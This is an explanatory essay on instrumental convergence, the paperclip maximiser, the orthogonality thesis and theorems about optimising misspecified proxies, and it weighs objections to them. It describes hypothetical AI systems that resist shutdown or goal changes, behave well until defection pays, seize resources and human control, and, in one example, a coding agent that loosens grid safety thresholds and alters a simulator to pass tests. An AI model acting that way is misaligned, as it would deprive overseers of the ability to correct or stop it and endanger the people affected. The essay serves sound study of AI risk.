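# Instrumental convergence and the argument that optimising a misspecified objective disempowers humans

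## What is the argument, and what does the paperclip maximiser illustrate?

Instrumental convergence is the idea that intelligent agents with very different aims would find many of the same means useful, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources. Writing on AI risk usually pairs it with an older worry, that a machine may pursue an objective that only roughly matches what its makers want. Together, the two ideas suggest that a very capable AI system with a flawed objective would have reason to take control away from people, even if its makers meant well and built no malice or ambition into it.

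The argument took its present shape between about 2000 and 2014, chiefly in the work of the philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford, the AI-risk researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky and the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro. They had no machine of the relevant kind to examine, so they reasoned about what an idealised agent would do and illustrated their reasoning with stories, the best known of which is about paperclips. Much of the later dispute is about whether their conclusions apply to the AI systems that people actually build.

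### Terms

A final goal is something an agent values for its own sake, while an instrumental goal is something it pursues because it helps with a final goal. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) gives the example of filing a tax return. Few people care about the form itself, but filing it avoids trouble that would interfere with much else they want. When the agent is a machine, "values" and "wants" refer to the outcomes its choices consistently favour, without implying anything about feelings.

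The true objective is what the designers, or humanity at large, actually want, whether or not anyone can write it down. Nobody can specify all of this for a machine, so designers make it work towards a proxy objective, a simpler or learned stand-in. A news site might use clicks as a proxy for readers' interest. A proxy is misspecified if it ranks some outcomes differently from the true objective, as clicks do when a misleading headline gets more of them than an honest one. Almost every proxy is misspecified in this sense, and most do no great harm. The harm depends largely on optimisation pressure, meaning how strongly and how widely a process searches for outcomes that score well on the proxy. Proxy failure occurs when optimising the proxy further makes outcomes worse by the true objective.

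The classic argument pictures the machine as an expected-utility maximiser, an agent that always picks the option with the highest probability-weighted value by its own measure. If U(o) is the value the agent assigns to an outcome o, and P(o | a) is the probability it gives to that outcome should it take action a, then it scores each action by adding up, over all the possible outcomes,

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

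and takes the action with the highest score. Suppose the measure is the number of paperclips. A plan certain to yield one million paperclips scores one million. A plan with one chance in ten of yielding twenty million, and otherwise none, scores two million, so the agent gambles. Yudkowsky, in *Paperclip maximizer*, defines the measure a little more fully, as the number of paperclips multiplied by the seconds that each one lasts, over the lifetime of the universe. This measure is linear: the billionth paperclip counts for as much as the first, and the agent never has enough. Yudkowsky adds that the agent need not be a perfect reasoner. It only has to prefer, among the plans it has evaluated, the one it expects to lead to more paperclips.

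Power here means an agent's ability to achieve a wide range of possible goals, though individual papers define it more exactly. Disempowerment is humanity's lasting loss of the ability to steer its own future. Extinction would be one form of it, but people could also live on in comfort with no say in what happens.

### The argument in six steps

With these terms the argument runs as follows.

1. An AI system has a misspecified objective, whether its designers wrote that objective or the system learned it in training.
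2. The system optimises this objective strongly.
3. The plans that score best by the objective are bad by human lights.
4. Power and survival help those plans.
5. The system therefore seeks power over humans.
6. It succeeds, and humanity loses the ability to steer its own future.

Steps 1 to 3 form an argument about proxies, but step 3 does not follow from steps 1 and 2 alone. For example, a decent exam is a misspecified measure of learning, yet most students who work hard for it learn something. Step 3 also requires reasons to think that a strong search will find cases where the proxy diverges from the true objective, and that the damage in those cases will be serious. Several theorems give such reasons under stated assumptions.

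Step 4 applies the instrumental convergence thesis, which does not depend on any mistake in the objective. Money and time are as useful to a swindler as to a famine-relief charity. The argument from instrumental convergence could therefore hold even if the argument about misspecified objectives failed, and vice versa.

The argument about proxies could be right even if instrumental convergence is wrong. In that case, a system that recommends articles might learn that anger keeps people reading, and make its readers steadily angrier and worse informed. That is a bad outcome from a misspecified objective, but the plan that scores best on that objective may require no control over anyone beyond choosing the next article. The harm could be large, but it would stop when somebody switched the system off, and the system would have no plan to prevent that.

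Even a machine whose objective matched what people want, such as human welfare, would do more good if it kept running and had more computers. It would also have reason to protect its goal from alteration. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) presents this last point as good news. He argues that a superintelligence (an intellect far better than the best human minds in practically every field) that starts out friendly can be relied on not to rid itself of its friendliness deliberately, because an agent that wants X will see that coming to want Y instead would make X less likely. The same reasoning is alarming for a machine that starts out with the wrong goal, because it would have reason to protect that goal too.

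The threat to human control appears only when both arguments hold, and even then two gaps remain. Step 5 is an inference from a reason to an action, but an agent with a reason to seize something may have a better reason to buy it or leave it alone. Step 6 depends on how the system's abilities compare with those of everyone who might resist it, which facts about goals can't settle. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a formal reconstruction from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, likewise lists the system's abilities as a separate premise, which a critic can reject while fully granting instrumental convergence. The premise is that a superintelligence has the means to bring any resources on Earth, humans included, under its control.

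### The paperclip maximiser

Bostrom's 2003 essay mentions paperclips in only two brief passages. One says that a superintelligence could have a completely arbitrary sole goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible, and would resist any attempt to change it. In the other, well-meaning programmers "make a big mistake in designing its goal system" and end up with such a machine, which turns first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), the book that brought the argument to a wide public, starts the scenario more concretely, with an AI that manages production in a factory and has the final goal of maximising the manufacture of paperclips. The Alignment Forum's *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, an encyclopedia entry on a website for alignment researchers, describes some of the steps between managing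 a factory and expanding into space.

At first the machine runs the factory well, because it has little power and this is the best way for it to get more paperclips. Its owners are pleased, and they could not tell it from one whose goal was to benefit the firm.

It then improves its own intelligence, which it values only as a means of making more paperclips. A more intelligent machine finds better ways to make them, and better ways to increase its intelligence further. In the Alignment Forum's version, this repeated self-improvement takes it far beyond human ability. The entry also allows for a less dramatic route, in which society has already handed so much over to automated systems that a machine of modest general intelligence can take control of the rest using some narrow technique.

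People may switch the paperclip maximiser off, or rewrite its goal once they see where things are heading, and either would mean fewer paperclips. As long as they can do this, cooperating is a better plan for the machine than openly defying them. Bostrom's 2012 paper describes how this changes, using the example of a machine that calculates the decimals of pi. Once the machine expects to get more decimals by destroying the human species than by cooperating, its behaviour "would instantly take a sinister turn". Its good conduct until then would have been hardly any evidence about its goal, because that conduct depended on its situation.

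Finally, the machine converts everything within reach. In a footnote to the same paper, Bostrom notes that humans might be threats to such an agent and are certainly physical resources. Yudkowsky's version, now a slogan of the field, is that the AI neither hates nor loves you, but you are made of atoms it can use for something else.

A modest target is no protection if the agent is a maximiser that cares about nothing else. Bostrom considers an agent whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. Suppose it has made them, and puts the probability that all 32 exist and meet the specification at 0.999. A recount might raise that to 0.9999. If recounting uses up nothing the agent cares about, even this tiny gain makes recounting score higher than stopping. The same is true of the next recount, and of acquiring extra equipment to make the counting more reliable. The chapter summary *Superintelligence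 12* gives the same reasoning for ten paperclips, under the book's name for this kind of failure, "infrastructure profusion". An agent with almost any competing use for its effort, or a small penalty for each resource it takes, would stop counting at some point, so the example does not show that every agent with a modest target would consume the planet.

The story assumes a machine that is, or soon becomes, superintelligent and that maximises a single goal without limit. This builds steps 2 and 6 into the set-up, so the story is not evidence for either. Bostrom has said that he does not expect the scenario to occur. Paperclips suited the purpose because no one is likely to build such a machine and because, unlike a cure for cancer, they stir no feelings. The objection that nobody would put a paperclip maximiser in charge of the world is correct, but it misses why paperclips were chosen. The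 Alignment Forum's entry gives a similar example with a nobler goal, in which a machine that cared only about eliminating cancer could succeed by vaporising everyone who might get it.

In the 2003 essay, Bostrom concluded that the overall risk would be lowest if people built superintelligence with great care and as soon as possible, because he thought it could help against other dangers, such as weapons based on nanotechnology.

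### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. It answers many people's first reaction to the paperclip story, which is that such a clever machine would notice how pointless its goal was. If that were true, the machine would abandon the goal at about the time it became intelligent enough to be dangerous. The name comes from geometry, where orthogonal axes are at right angles, so a point can move along one without moving along the other.

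Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. This definition makes the orthogonality thesis plausible. The ability to find a route to a destination works for any destination, and an agent can judge a goal pointless only by some standard of what matters. The paperclip maximiser's only standard is paperclips. Bostrom admits some exceptions, since a very simple system could not hold a very complicated goal in memory, and a highly intelligent agent with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

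The more serious objection comes from moral philosophy. Perhaps there are moral facts, and perhaps anyone who fully understands them is moved to act on them, so a sufficiently intelligent machine would come to act morally. One reply draws on David Hume, who held that beliefs never move anyone to act without some desire. Bostrom points out that the thesis can survive even if Hume was wrong, because a machine might plan superbly and still lack whatever faculty is needed to understand moral facts fully. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pains in the usual way but is indifferent to any that will fall on a Tuesday. Parfit thought such a man irrational, but the man could still be very good at getting what he wants, which is the ability that makes a machine dangerous.

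This reply works by defining intelligence narrowly, but it leaves the thesis as a claim about which minds are possible, not how often each kind will arise. Bostrom writes that the thesis concerns logical possibility and does not imply that giving a superintelligence some chosen goal would be easy in practice. If the training that makes a system good at planning also tends to give it something like ordinary human concerns, paperclip maximisers will be rare even though the thesis is true.

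Bostrom argues that an AI with a simple goal, such as counting grains of sand, is not only possible but likely, because it would be easier to create than one with human-like values. This was a natural assumption in 2012, when people pictured programmers writing a goal into the code. Developers now train models on enormous quantities of human writing, so it is no longer obvious that counting sand would be easier to instil as a goal than human-like values.

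The paperclip example depends on the orthogonality thesis, which implies that intelligence alone does not bring good values. The thesis does not imply that bad values are the normal result, since it equally allows for a superintelligence whose sole aim is to serve humanity. Bostrom mentions such a superintelligence in his 2003 essay, in the same paragraph where he first brings up paperclips.

### A badly worded order, or a goal that training produced

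There are two accounts of how the machine came to have the goal of making paperclips, and people who use the example often misunderstand each other because they assume different ones.

In the popular reading of the paperclip maximiser, a manager asks for as many paperclips as possible but forgets to add "within reason", and the machine follows the order literally. Researchers call this kind of specification error a failure of outer alignment. Bostrom's factory fits this reading well, and so does another example from his 2014 book, in which an AI given the goal "make us smile" paralyses human facial muscles into permanent beaming smiles. The designers used smiles as a proxy for happiness and overlooked other ways of producing them.

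In Yudkowsky's own version, the designers try to give the machine a worthwhile goal and never want or ask for paperclips. Their methods leave it with a different goal, which looks random from a human point of view. The most efficient way to satisfy that goal happens to be making tiny molecular shapes that resemble paperclips, which is why the Alignment Forum now prefers the term "squiggles". Researchers call this mismatch between the intended and learned goals a failure of inner alignment. A closely related term is goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns a goal that matches the intended one in training but departs from it in new situations.

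The historical record does not show which reading is the original. Yudkowsky mentioned a machine intent on making endless paperclips on a mailing list in March 2003, a few months before Bostrom presented his essay at a conference, but Bostrom may well have written the essay by then. Yudkowsky did not say in that message how the machine had acquired its goal, and he explained the intended lesson years later. Bostrom's essay fits neither reading perfectly, because it attributes the problem to a mistake in designing the goal system, which is broader than a careless order.

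The difference matters because the two problems need different remedies. A badly worded order can be fixed by better wording, or by a machine that asks what its owner meant. Bostrom proposed something like this in 2003, when he suggested that people could ask a superintelligence to work out the intention behind a request. This remedy comes too late if training has already produced the wrong goal, because the machine may understand what its makers intended but have no final goal that gives it a reason to act on that intention. Yudkowsky's reading is also closer to how developers now make AI systems, since they adjust a model by training rather than writing out its goals line by line. The popular reading still has some relevance because people give these systems orders in plain language, and orders leave things out. Step 1 of the argument covers both badly worded orders and wrong goals produced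 by training.

### Midas, Wiener and the Riemann hypothesis

The worry about badly chosen goals is much older than computers. In the Greek myth that Ovid retells, King Midas asks the god Bacchus to let everything he touches turn to gold. Bacchus grants the wish exactly as worded, and Midas finds that he cannot eat or drink. But when Midas begs him to take the gift back, Bacchus does. The story contains the first three steps of the argument but not the last three, because the golden touch does nothing to prevent its own removal.

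Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, applied the same idea to learning machines in a 1960 article in *Science*. He imagined a machine that learns to conduct a war by playing war games. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may win on points while sacrificing everything the country cares about, even its survival. Wiener also added a condition that is not in the myth. He argued that when people cannot effectively interfere with a machine once they have started it, because it acts too fast or its actions cannot be undone, they should be quite sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they want. His machine escapes control without trying to, only because it acts so fast.

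Marvin Minsky, a co-founder of the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, suggested an example of a machine that takes control because control is useful. A program is told to settle the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the function that governs how the prime numbers are spread. Its computers are too weak, so it takes over the Earth's resources to build better ones. In a larger version in Bostrom's 2014 book, the AI turns the whole solar system into "computronium", matter arranged for computing. The goal looks innocent because it concerns nothing in the physical world. The result isn't perverse either, as it was for Midas, since the program produces the proof the mathematicians asked for. All the harm lies in the means, so of the old examples this one shows step 4 most clearly. The objective is still misspecified in the sense defined above, because it ranks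 a dead planet with a proof above a living planet without one.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and its model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. According to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, the proof fills 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step, and independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several checking programs. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge on the work. By his account, he brought together two ideas in a simplified setting and guided them to the right analogous problem, but Claude "far outpaced" him near the end.

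One detail of Minsky's story now looks wrong, because existing computers were enough to solve the problem. But that result concerns only one problem in number theory, and an unbounded maximiser would not have been satisfied with it. The mathematicians accepted the proof after running several checkers, and Williams remarks that it could be mistaken only if all of them had unnoticed bugs. A machine whose single final goal was to get the answer right would have kept going because of that small remaining doubt, as the other machine did with its 32 paperclips.

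The collaboration did not test the thought experiment. Minsky's story is about an agent whose only goal is the proof and which is free to act accordingly. Claude worked on a problem chosen by a mathematician, who also guided much of the work, and nothing in Alpöge's account suggests that Claude treated the rest of the world as raw material. The proof does refute a cruder idea that readers can take from the story, that any system able to settle the Riemann hypothesis would have to be a machine of Minsky's kind.

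Yudkowsky took the news as a grave warning, though for a different reason. He called the hypothesis the one mathematical result that people had named in advance as a sign of dangerously advanced AI, and argued that the methods behind the proof should extend to anything one can definitely test, including improving AI itself. Williams takes that view seriously but also presents another, that the ability may not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and programming, and the same models may keep struggling to plan a wedding. The two views differ about AI's capabilities, which affect how soon a system could optimise as strongly as step 2 requires or overcome human resistance as in step 6. Neither view settles what such a system would be trying to achieve.

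## Why can optimising an incomplete objective make things worse?

Step 3 of the argument is that the plans which score best by a flawed objective are bad for people. In a short online comment, *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a standard AI textbook, gave a reason why the flaw should matter so much. If a system optimises a function of n variables but its objective depends on only k of them, it will often push the others to extreme values, which may be very bad if people care about any of them. Russell compared this to the story of Midas: "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". For example, if a self-driving taxi's objective includes only the time taken to reach the airport, its best plan keeps no safety margin that would add even a second to the trip.

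The word "often" needs support. *If current AIs are mostly weird in extreme cases, what's the problem?*, a web supplement to a book on AI risk, cites a theorem that if the objective is linear and the available options form a shape with flat sides, then one of the corners is a best option, provided a best option exists. But not every variable has to be at an extreme value at a corner. In a diamond with corners at (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), x is largest at (1, 0), where y is in the middle of its range. Russell's conclusion therefore needs another premise, that changing the omitted variable allows more of what the objective rewards.

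### A world with a limited budget

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) built a model with such a premise. Each state of the world is a list of numbers, one for each feature people care about. People always prefer more of any feature, other things being equal. But raising any feature uses more resources, and only states that stay within a fixed resource limit are possible. Each feature also has a lower bound.

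The designers give a machine a proxy objective that depends on only some of the features. The machine then changes the world step by step, and in the long run the proxy reaches the highest value that the cost limit and the lower bounds allow. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume nothing about the route the machine takes.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that recommends online content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and the true value is the sum of the four. The squares of the four numbers may add up to at most 100, which represents users' limited attention. The designers put revenue and engagement quality in the proxy because well-being is very hard to measure. When the researchers ran the example, true value rose at first, levelled off and then fell below where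 it had started. The same happened whichever two features they put in the proxy. This is because maximising the sum of two features gives those two about 7.1 each and the others nothing, for a total of about 14.1, while an even split gives each feature 5, for a total of 20.

They prove that if the machine settles on a final state, every feature that the proxy omits is at its lower bound. To see why, suppose the recommender has settled on a state where the diversity of content is still above its lower bound. Reducing diversity slightly would free some resources without changing the proxy score, because the proxy does not depend on diversity. Using those resources to increase advertising revenue would raise the score while staying within the resource limit, so the original state did not maximise the proxy. The same reasoning excludes any state in which an omitted feature is above its lower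 bound.

The proof holds however small the gain is, so the machine gives up a large amount of diversity for a tiny amount of revenue if that is the only trade left.

The proof does require that cutting an omitted feature always frees resources, which is often untrue outside the model. A mining company's objective may omit the health of its miners, but sick miners dig less coal, so up to a point the company looks after their health anyway. An omitted feature is protected as long as the measured features depend on it, but that dependence can end when technology changes, for instance when the company buys machines that dig without miners.

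### An example with two features

Driving the omitted features to their lower bounds sounds bad, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that it may not even be a mistake. The philosopher Sven Neth (2026), in *Against Proxy Optimization*, examines when it is, using a world with only two features, say happiness (x) and beauty (y). True value is x + y. Neither feature can go below zero, and the cost limit is

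2^x + 2^y ≤ 20

so each further unit of a feature costs twice as much as the one before. The best possible state divides the budget equally, at about (3.32, 3.32), and is worth about 6.64.

Suppose beauty is too hard to measure, so the designers use happiness (x) alone as the proxy. Maximising the proxy puts as much of the budget as possible into happiness and leaves beauty at zero. The resulting state, about (4.25, 0), is worth only 4.25. The table shows one route there from (3, 3), in which the machine uses up the spare budget before it reduces beauty.

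| Happiness (x, the proxy) | Beauty (y) | True value (x + y) |
|---|---|---|
| 3.00 | 3 | 6.00 |
| 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
| 4.00 | 2 | 6.00 |
| 4.17 | 1 | 5.17 |
| 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

At first, optimising the proxy raises true value almost to its maximum. Then each unit of beauty given up adds less happiness than the last, falling from about 0.42 for the first unit to less than 0.08 for the final one. Someone who checked only the proxy would see steady improvement throughout.

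If the world starts at (2, 2), worth 4, the machine ends in the same place, worth 4.25, so people end up slightly better off than if they had never switched it on. The later optimisation still does harm, because on a similar route true value climbs to 6 at (4, 2) before it falls back. People who complain about proxies can therefore mean that the result is worse than the best possible, worse than an earlier point on the way, or worse than doing nothing.

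### Can the damage be unlimited?

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem makes a much stronger claim than the example does. Pick any level of true value, however low. They show that optimising any proxy which omits a feature eventually brings true value down to that level or below it, provided that the omitted feature's lower bound is low enough. This holds for every such proxy and every level if and only if the world satisfies a condition called compactness. If U is true value and C is cost, with C(s) ≤ 0 meaning that state s is affordable, then for every level u the set

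{ s : C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u }

must be compact, which for sets of this kind means that it includes its own edges and does not stretch away endlessly in any direction. In ordinary terms, if anyone changes the world far enough in any direction, the result is either unaffordable or worth less than u. The condition tends to hold when features have diminishing returns, so that each further unit of cost buys less and less true value.

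The proof extends the earlier one. By compactness, one of the feasible states whose true value is at least u has the highest proxy score. Starting from that state, lowering an omitted feature slightly frees resources to raise a measured one, which gives a still higher score. No feasible state whose true value is at least u can score that high. Since the machine eventually passes this score and stays above it, true value must end up below u.

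Neth's example satisfies the condition, and changing the lower bound on beauty illustrates the theorem. If beauty could fall to −10, the proxy's optimum would be worth about −5.7, and if it could fall to −100, about −95.7. Happiness would hardly change, because it cannot exceed about 4.32 however far beauty falls.

In another of Neth's examples, the limit is x + y ≤ 5, true value is x + 2y and the proxy is y. Compactness fails because x can fall without limit, but each unit moved from x to y still raises true value by one. A proxy that omits something people care about can therefore be harmless if what it measures is always the better use of resources.

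Neth objects that the theorem shows only that optimising a proxy would make things worse if the lower bounds were low enough, and perhaps they aren't. Starting from (2, 2), people end up better off because beauty cannot go below zero. Zero is also the natural lower bound in the recommender example, because a squared cost rises with a feature only while the feature is above zero. True value therefore stops falling at about 14.1.

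Neth also objects that compactness excludes any value function that is bounded below, meaning one with a limit on how bad things can get. If u is below that limit, every state within the resource limit is worth at least u. The set of these states is unbounded, and so not compact, because the condition ignores the features' lower bounds. But proxy failure does not require unlimited badness. Neth replaces x + y with a function that maps the same sum into the range between 0 and 1. The ranking of states stays the same and the machine still ends up in the corner, but the theorem no longer applies.

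The objection matters because there are good reasons to use bounded values. Unbounded values cause well-known problems for decisions under uncertainty, where a tiny chance of an enormous loss can outweigh everything else. Later work on catastrophic proxies has mostly avoided them. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), for example, confines true value to the range from −1 to 1. So "arbitrarily costly" is best read as a description of unbounded value functions only. Human extinction can still be at or near the bottom of a bounded scale.

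### Neth's balance conditions

Neth accepts the theorem that omitted features fall to their lower bounds, and proposes two further conditions that would make that result bad.

Minimal Balance is the condition that every state with the highest possible true value has at least one feature omitted from the proxy above its lower bound. It follows that the proxy's optimum is not the best state. This is a modest assumption, but it can fail even for a feature that people value. Suppose true value is x + 2y, the proxy is y, and increasing x takes so many resources that the limit becomes 2^(x+3) + 2^y ≤ 20, again with neither feature below zero. The best state then keeps x at zero, so omitting x from the objective does no harm.

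Actual Balance requires that, when the machine starts, some omitted feature is above its lower bound and every possible state with that feature at its lower bound is worse than the starting state. If so, the machine eventually leaves people worse off than if they had done nothing. The start at (3, 3) meets this condition because it is worth 6 and no state without beauty is worth more than 4.25. The start at (2, 2) doesn't meet it, but Minimal Balance holds for both starts because the best state is the same.

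Neth gives the example of an academic department that measures research by counting publications. At first the count and the quality of research rise together. Then the staff start to publish variations on the same paper, and their work becomes less significant, which the count doesn't measure. Actual Balance holds if the department's work has some significance now and no number of insignificant papers would be better than its current output.

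Both conditions still hold when true value is bounded, and neither requires exact numbers for how good each state is. Minimal Balance depends only on which states are best, and Actual Balance only on a ranking of states, which may be incomplete. But a ranking doesn't show how much worse one state is than another. On the original scale, going from (3, 3) to the proxy's optimum loses 1.75 out of 6. On the squeezed scale, the same move loses only about 0.01 out of a possible 1. Actual Balance holds on both scales, so it can establish that the machine does harm but not that the harm is catastrophic.

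Actual Balance also comes close to assuming its conclusion. Once every omitted feature is certain to reach its lower bound, the condition amounts to the claim that at least one of those losses would outweigh anything the machine could provide in exchange. That is easy to believe of breathable air, but harder to believe of the variety of typefaces on shop signs if the machine also cures most diseases. The mathematics therefore turns the general worry about proxies into a question about particular features, which people have to answer separately for each feature.

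Economists reached a related conclusion about employees in a 1991 model by Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, in which workers with several tasks shift effort towards the ones that are easier to measure. In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) apply this model to AI systems. They prove that, under their assumptions, an optimised system never puts more effort than it should into qualities that its evaluators do not measure, and usually puts in less. Their result compares the system's output with the best possible output, and a system can fall short of that and still be well worth having. The result is therefore closer to what Minimal Balance supports than to what Actual Balance supports.

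### Where the model stops

All these theorems describe where optimisation ends, but not how quickly it gets there. A machine might reach the harmful stretch of the curve within a day or only after a century. Neth accepts this limit and replies that it would be foolish to hope that everyone is dead before proxies fail. That reply is fair if nobody stops the process, but in practice people revise school tests, sales targets and ranking formulas all the time, often because they have noticed the damage.

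The model also assumes that the machine knows exactly what each change will do. Neth suggests letting each number stand for the expected amount of a feature instead, and the theorems still hold. But expected amounts leave out some information. An even chance of getting both happiness and beauty or neither has the same expected amounts as an even chance of getting happiness alone or beauty alone, but many people would not regard the two as equally good. The model also leaves out other people and other machines. In reality they resist the machine's changes, and some of the changes they cause may protect an omitted feature by accident.

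The theorems mainly cover proxies that omit features entirely. They also cover some proxies that merely correlate with what people want, because the proof that omitted features fall to their lower bounds does not depend on people valuing the measured ones. For instance, suppose people care only about x, and the designers measure y because the two have usually risen together. If both draw on the same budget, a machine that maximises y leaves nothing for x, and the correlation disappears. Neth notes that a proxy might instead include every feature but weigh them wrongly. The theorems do not cover this case, but *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) shows that some proxies of this kind can also be catastrophic.

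Even a small weight on the omitted feature can change the outcome. In Wang and Huang's model, part of the system's behaviour follows the true objective and part follows the evaluation, so unmeasured qualities get too little effort, but not necessarily none. In Neth's world, a machine that maximises x + 0.1y instead of x stops at about (4.18, 0.86), which is worth about 5.05. That is still worse than (3, 3), but some beauty remains. Whether a trained AI system gives any weight to things its training signal did not measure is an empirical question.

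### When human control is the omitted feature

The model does not explicitly represent power. The theorems apply to disempowerment only if people's ability to steer their own future is, like diversity of content or beauty, a feature that the objective omits and the machine can trade away.

Hardly any instruction or performance measure includes human control, because the people who write them take it for granted. It would also be difficult to add, because it is at least as hard to measure as the well-being of a community. For example, a count of how often officials approve an AI system's proposals would stay high if the officials kept approving them but stopped reading them.

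It is less obvious that reducing human control would help the machine score higher. Often it would not. A recommender, for example, needs engineers to repair its servers and users who choose to open the app. As in the miners' case, the measured features depend on the omitted one. The instrumental convergence thesis would explain why reducing human control helps the machine, because it implies that people who could interfere are an obstacle to it. Russell's 2014 comment, recorded in AI Impacts' *Stuart Russell’s description of AI risk*, includes a version of the thesis, and his *If We Succeed* (2022) adds that machines may act in advance to secure their objective. But the thesis has to come from outside the model, because the model includes nobody who competes with the machine.

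As with the 32 paperclips, a modest target does not automatically remove the incentive. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* considers an AI that should keep the output of widgets, X, close to some ordinary number T, and loses points according to the square of the error. Its expected score is

−(E[X] − T)² − Var(X)

where E[X] is the average output and Var(X) is how much output varies around that average. Doing the job in the normal way takes care of the first term. The second improves whenever the AI makes output steadier, and perfect steadiness in an unpredictable world would take a great deal of control, over suppliers and eventually over anyone who might interfere. But a warehouse full of spare widgets also makes output steadier, and costs far less than taking over the world.

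The machine must also be able to reduce human control. In the model it can reach any state the resource constraint allows, but no present-day recommender could remove humanity's control over the future, even if doing so would increase clicks. The effective lower bound on human control falls as machines become more capable. Neth's first objection, that lower bounds may save us, is therefore a good reason for calm about weak systems but gives little reason for calm about very strong ones.

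If control did fall to its lower bound, the balance conditions would apply to it as they do to any other feature. Actual Balance would require every possible future without human control to be worse than the present. Some people would accept that claim, but others would want to know how comfortable, healthy and otherwise free people would be in such a future.

Human control also differs from other omitted features because people need it to correct the proxy, however much they value it for its own sake. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that people can avoid the bad outcome by changing the proxy as they go. At each stage, they have the machine optimise the features where additional resources would currently add the most true value, and they replace the proxy before it stops working. True value then rises at every stage, as long as the machine wastes nothing and changes the world slowly compared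 with the time people take to react. Neth doubts that anyone could follow this procedure, because it requires measuring every feature and true value itself, and people use proxies because they cannot make those measurements. Stopping the machine when things get worse requires less knowledge. Russell's *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* proposes a different safeguard, a machine that is uncertain what people want and so generally avoids disturbing things whose value it does not know.

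People can change the proxy or stop the machine only if they can still intervene, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell state that the machine must not hinder them. People who start at (3, 3) can then stop the machine near the top of the curve, at 6.58, and keep the gain. If the machine has traded away their ability to intervene for a slightly higher score, nobody can stop it there, and the long-run theorems apply to everything else the objective left out.

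## How accurate would an objective have to be?

If an objective leaves something out, strong optimisation tends to drive the omitted feature to its lower bound. Yudkowsky (2009), in *Value is Fragile*, argued that even a small omission could leave a future with almost nothing of worth. He claimed that to avoid this, the goals that shape the future must inherit human values reliably and in detail.

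Yudkowsky's main example is a mind that has nearly all human values and lacks only boredom, the dislike of repetition. It would work out the single best experience and replay it until the end of time. Another example is a mind that wants the feeling of having made a discovery or helped a friend, but does not care whether it has done either. He adds that not every omission would be this destructive, but more than one would.

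The claim is partly about how the components of value combine. In Neth's world of happiness and beauty, value was the sum of the two, so a world without beauty was still worth 4.25 out of a possible 6.64. If value were their product, the same world would be worth nothing. Yudkowsky's examples make it plausible that some components of human value combine more like a product, but he offers no proof and refers readers to his several hundred earlier blog posts. His examples also assume a mind that alone controls the whole future and never stops optimising. Two papers from 2026 try to replace such examples with theorems.

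### Counting the bits

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* concerns objectives that score outcomes regardless of how they came about, whereas training a system to imitate people scores its actions. Scoring outcomes lets a designer reward a cure for cancer without knowing how to find one, but it also leaves the system free to use methods that nobody thought to forbid. In the paper's example, a coding agent maintains the software of an energy grid, and its objective rewards fewer power cuts and more passed simulation tests. Most power cuts are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them. It then alters the simulator so that the software still passes the tests.

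The paper defines a catastrophe as an average result below some threshold between two baselines. The first baseline is the best result from an uninformed policy, meaning behaviour that reflects no knowledge of the world or of what people want. A humanoid robot controlled by an untrained network would fall over and lie there, which is useless but does little harm. The second baseline is the result of optimising an uninformed reward function. A superintelligent robot that knows the world thoroughly but optimises an arbitrary goal may rearrange everything into a state that people would find worthless.

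This definition assumes that the second robot does much worse than the first. It is also rather broad, because the threshold may be as high as the first baseline. In that case "catastrophe" means only that the system does worse, on average, than one that does nothing useful.

The main theorem gives the least information about the true objective that a proxy must contain if a fully capable optimiser is to stay above the threshold. Let T be the threshold, on a scale where the best possible value is 1. Let b be the baseline term, which is the average true value of optimising an arbitrary goal plus half a standard deviation. Let p be attainability, the chance that a capable agent could bring about a given outcome if it tried, taking the outcome for which this chance is highest. Then

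bits ≥ (1/p) × [ T log₂(T/b) + (1 − T) log₂((1 − T)/(1 − b)) ]

The designers do not know in advance which outcomes will be attainable, so they must in effect supply a list of acceptable outcomes long enough to include an attainable one. If each outcome has a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, the list needs about a million entries. The expression in square brackets is roughly what it takes to specify each entry.

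For a threshold of 0.5 and a baseline term of 0.01, an entry requires about 2.3 bits. With attainability of one in a million, the bound is about 2.3 million bits, or less than 300 kilobytes, which is smaller than most phone photographs. If people convey their preferences by choosing between two options, each choice supplies at most one bit, so they would need to make at least 2.3 million choices, which is a lot of work but not impossible. The bound is only a minimum, so an objective with that much information could still be unsafe.

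| Baseline term | Attainability | Minimum information |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | one in a million | 0.3 megabytes |
| 0.01 | one in a billion | 290 megabytes |
| 0.000001 | one in a million | 1.1 megabytes |
| 10⁻¹⁰⁰ | one in a million | 21 megabytes |

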